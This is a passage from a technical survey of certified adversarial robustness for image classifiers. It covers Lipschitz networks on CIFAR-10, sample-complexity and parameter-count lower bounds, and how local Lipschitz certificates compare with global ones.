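The critic's output should be high on A and low on B. A has more of its weight on the right and B has more on the left, so the critic's objective is largest when its output rises all the way from 1 to 10. The B point at 11 then gets a higher output than the A point at 0, so no threshold separates the classes, and the best one misclassifies a fifth of the examples. Béthune and colleagues prove that in other cases the error can come arbitrarily close to one half.

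In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained the same 1-Lipschitz architecture on CIFAR-10 with different losses. One loss gave 93.2% clean accuracy, and another gave 61.7% certified robust accuracy (CRA) at the usual radius of 36/255. The architecture can therefore generalise about as well as an ordinary convolutional network, but no known loss achieves both results at once.

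### Why a robust classifier can exist but be impossible to learn

Building the classifier from distances requires knowing every possible image of each class, but training provides only a finite sample. Prach and Lampert prove that this can make robust learning impossible even when ordinary learning is easy.

The construction works for any number of training examples. With 50,000 examples, each one has 23 coordinates. The first 22 are each 1 or −1 at random, which gives about 4.2 million combinations. A fixed but arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination. The last coordinate is a tiny number whose sign always matches the label.

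Ordinary classification is trivial because the sign of the last coordinate gives the answer. An attacker can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier must use the other 22. One such classifier rounds each of them to 1 or −1 and looks up the label for that combination. But the labels follow an arbitrary rule, so knowing the label of one combination doesn't help predict any other. The 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of the combinations, and the learner has to guess the rest. Averaged over all possible rules, its accuracy under attack is at most 50.6%.

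The number of examples needed doubles with each extra coordinate. Prach and Lampert also prove an upper bound on this number. If inputs have d coordinates, each between 0 and 1, and some classifier is robust to changes of size δ in the maximum norm, then about 37 × (1/δ)ᵈ examples are enough for a simple nearest-neighbour method to be 99% accurate under attacks of size δ/2. For the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image and δ = 0.1, this is 37 × 10³⁰⁷² examples, so the guarantee has no practical use for images.

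Prach and Lampert found a milder form of the same problem in CIFAR-10, whose real images have much more structure than an arbitrary rule. They split the images into principal components, which are directions in pixel space ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then trained ordinary networks on selected components.

| Components kept | Share of the variance | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
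| 1–16 | 72% | 43% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% |
| 2,049–3,072 | 0.02% | 39% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% |

The components after the first 512 are enough for 85% accuracy, although the images barely vary along them. A small perturbation can erase such faint differences, so a robust classifier has to rely on stronger ones. With the 16 strongest components, a 1-Lipschitz network can certify 97% of the training images, but these components contain little information that carries over to new images. With the combination in the last row, a 1-Lipschitz network had a certified robust accuracy (CRA) of only 35%.

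Lipschitz networks can fit a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 given enough training, and their main weakness is generalisation. This helps to settle an apparent disagreement about capacity. Hu and colleagues report that earlier Lipschitz networks often underfit even CIFAR-100, and Lai and colleagues designed their loss around limited capacity. But Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks for 3,000 passes through CIFAR-10 with a demanding margin and no data augmentation, and one of them certified nearly all the training images at a radius of 1, seven times the usual radius. It did much worse on test images. Larger datasets may still need larger networks.

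Prach and Lampert trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, making more passes through the smaller subsets to keep the total computation the same. Each doubling of the data raised CRA by about 5 points. Adding computation without data helped much less, and the benefit levelled off.

If each doubling of the training data adds 5 points, raising CRA from 61.7% to 93.2%, the clean accuracy that the same architecture reached, would take more than six doublings, or about four million real images. The true number would probably be higher, because on MNIST, where CRA is already high, the gains shrink as CRA approaches 100%.

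### The number of parameters needed for a smooth fit

A smooth fit may also require a large network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied networks that fit noisy labels, meaning labels that the input does not fully determine. With n training examples, d input dimensions and p parameters, a network that fits the labels more closely than the noise level must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

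√(nd/p),

leaving out constants and logarithms. Fitting the labels at all takes roughly n parameters. Fitting them with a Lipschitz constant of order 1 takes about nd, which is d times as many.

The reason is that a smooth function in many dimensions is nearly constant on most inputs. The law assumes that the data have this property, called isoperimetry, as points spread evenly over a sphere do. The chance that a given L-Lipschitz function matches the noise in n examples is then about exp(−nd/L²), up to constants in the exponent. A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. For one of them to match the noise, p must be at least about nd/L², and solving for L gives the formula.

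CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 154 million.

| Parameters | √(nd/p) for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 10 |
| 15 million | 3.2 |
| 154 million | 1 |

For ImageNet photographs 224 pixels wide, nd is about 190 billion, nearly a hundred times the size of the largest LipNeXt.

These numbers show how the requirement grows, but they are not exact thresholds. The formula applies to inputs rescaled to a length of about one, whereas CIFAR-10 images have a length of about 30. If photographs lie near a set with far fewer dimensions than pixels, the relevant d is also smaller. The law also requires a family of functions that varies smoothly with its parameters, and weights that are not enormous. It applies only to networks that fit the noise. CIFAR-10 has few wrong labels, and a classifier that ignores them avoids the lower bound.

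*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the analysis to general data and argues that a parameter count proportional to n may be enough there. Even under the original assumptions, having nd parameters only makes a smooth fit possible and does not ensure good results on new images. With 256 million parameters, LipNeXt exceeds the CIFAR-10 figure, but its CRA at the usual radius was only 73.2% without generated images.

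### Whether a bound must hold everywhere

Critics of global limits argue that a classifier needs to be smooth only near the data. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives the example of training points 0 and 1 with different labels. A function that jumps from one label to the other at ½ has no Lipschitz constant, yet neither prediction changes until the input has moved by ½. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) calls a global limit "not meaningful" for such sharp functions unless it is large, because a small limit would keep the training error above zero.

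That objection assumes a fixed scale for the outputs. If two CIFAR-10 images are 0.212 apart and their outputs must differ by 1, the slope between them must be at least 4.7. But a classifier's predictions depend only on the order of its logits. In the two-point example, the function f(x) = x with a threshold at ½ gives the same predictions, has a constant of 1, and certifies both points up to the full distance of ½. The result of Leino and colleagues described earlier extends this to any finite set of images by showing that some function can certify with a global constant whatever can be certified with local constants.

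A more practical objection is that a trained network may be steep only in places that don't matter for a given image. In 2017, Matthias Hein and Maksym Andriushchenko proved a certificate that accounts for this. If S is the largest slope of the gap between the winning logit and a rival within distance R of the input x, the rival cannot overtake the winner within the smaller of R and the gap at x divided by S. One can choose the R that gives the largest radius.

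Suppose the gap is 1 and its slope is at most 2 within distance 0.3 of x but reaches 10 elsewhere. The global slope certifies a radius of 0.1, while the local slope, with R = 0.3, certifies a radius of 0.3. Brau and colleagues note that taking the largest slope over all inputs turns this result into the ordinary global certificate. S is hard to find because it is the steepest slope anywhere in the ball of radius R around x. Hein and Andriushchenko derived bounds on S for kernel classifiers and for networks with one hidden layer.

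In 2018, Weng and colleagues proposed CLEVER, an estimate for larger networks. It measures the slope at many random points in the ball and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to extrapolate from the largest values to S. The resulting score is useful for comparing networks, but it is not a certificate, because the samples may miss the steepest region. If a steep region fills a millionth of the ball, half a million random points will all miss it 61% of the time. The estimate of S is then too low and the radius too large.

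Ian Goodfellow made this objection the same year and showed that gradient masking can make CLEVER overestimate robustness. For example, rounding a network's inputs makes its gradient zero almost everywhere, so the gradients CLEVER samples are zero even though an attacker can still change the prediction. Weng and colleagues replied with a version that ignores the rounding when it computes gradients. This version handles known forms of masking, but its result is still an estimate.

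In 2021, Yujia Huang and colleagues found a way to train networks with guaranteed local bounds. For each image, their method identifies the hidden units whose output is constant throughout the ball, such as ReLU units that stay at zero. It removes their rows and columns from the weight matrices before multiplying the spectral norms. In the two-unit network for |x|, the unit ReLU(−x) stays off within 0.5 of x = 1, and removing it lowers the product bound from 2 to the correct value of 1. Around x = 0.3, each unit is on for some inputs within that distance, so the bound remains 2.

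They also capped the activations at a learned maximum, so units could be constant at the top of their range as well as at zero. On CIFAR-10, this raised CRA at 36/255 to 60.7%, compared with 58.4% for GloRo with a similar network. In 2022, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues obtained tighter local bounds by tracking linear bounds on the entries of the Jacobian, though mainly to analyse already trained networks.

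Later networks with global bounds have overtaken these results. LiResNet reached 69.8% without generated images, although it is much larger and uses a different loss. Local bounds may also help little if the global bound is tight. In the ordinary network that Tsuzuku and colleagues examined, nearly all of the slack in the global bound came from multiplying the layers' norms, and orthogonal layers make that product far more accurate.

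Defenders of global bounds emphasise speed. Massena and colleagues accept pessimistic segmentation certificates because certification then takes almost no longer than a single evaluation, whereas a local bound requires a new calculation for every input. A system can also combine the two by certifying most images with the global bound and calculating a local one only for the rest.
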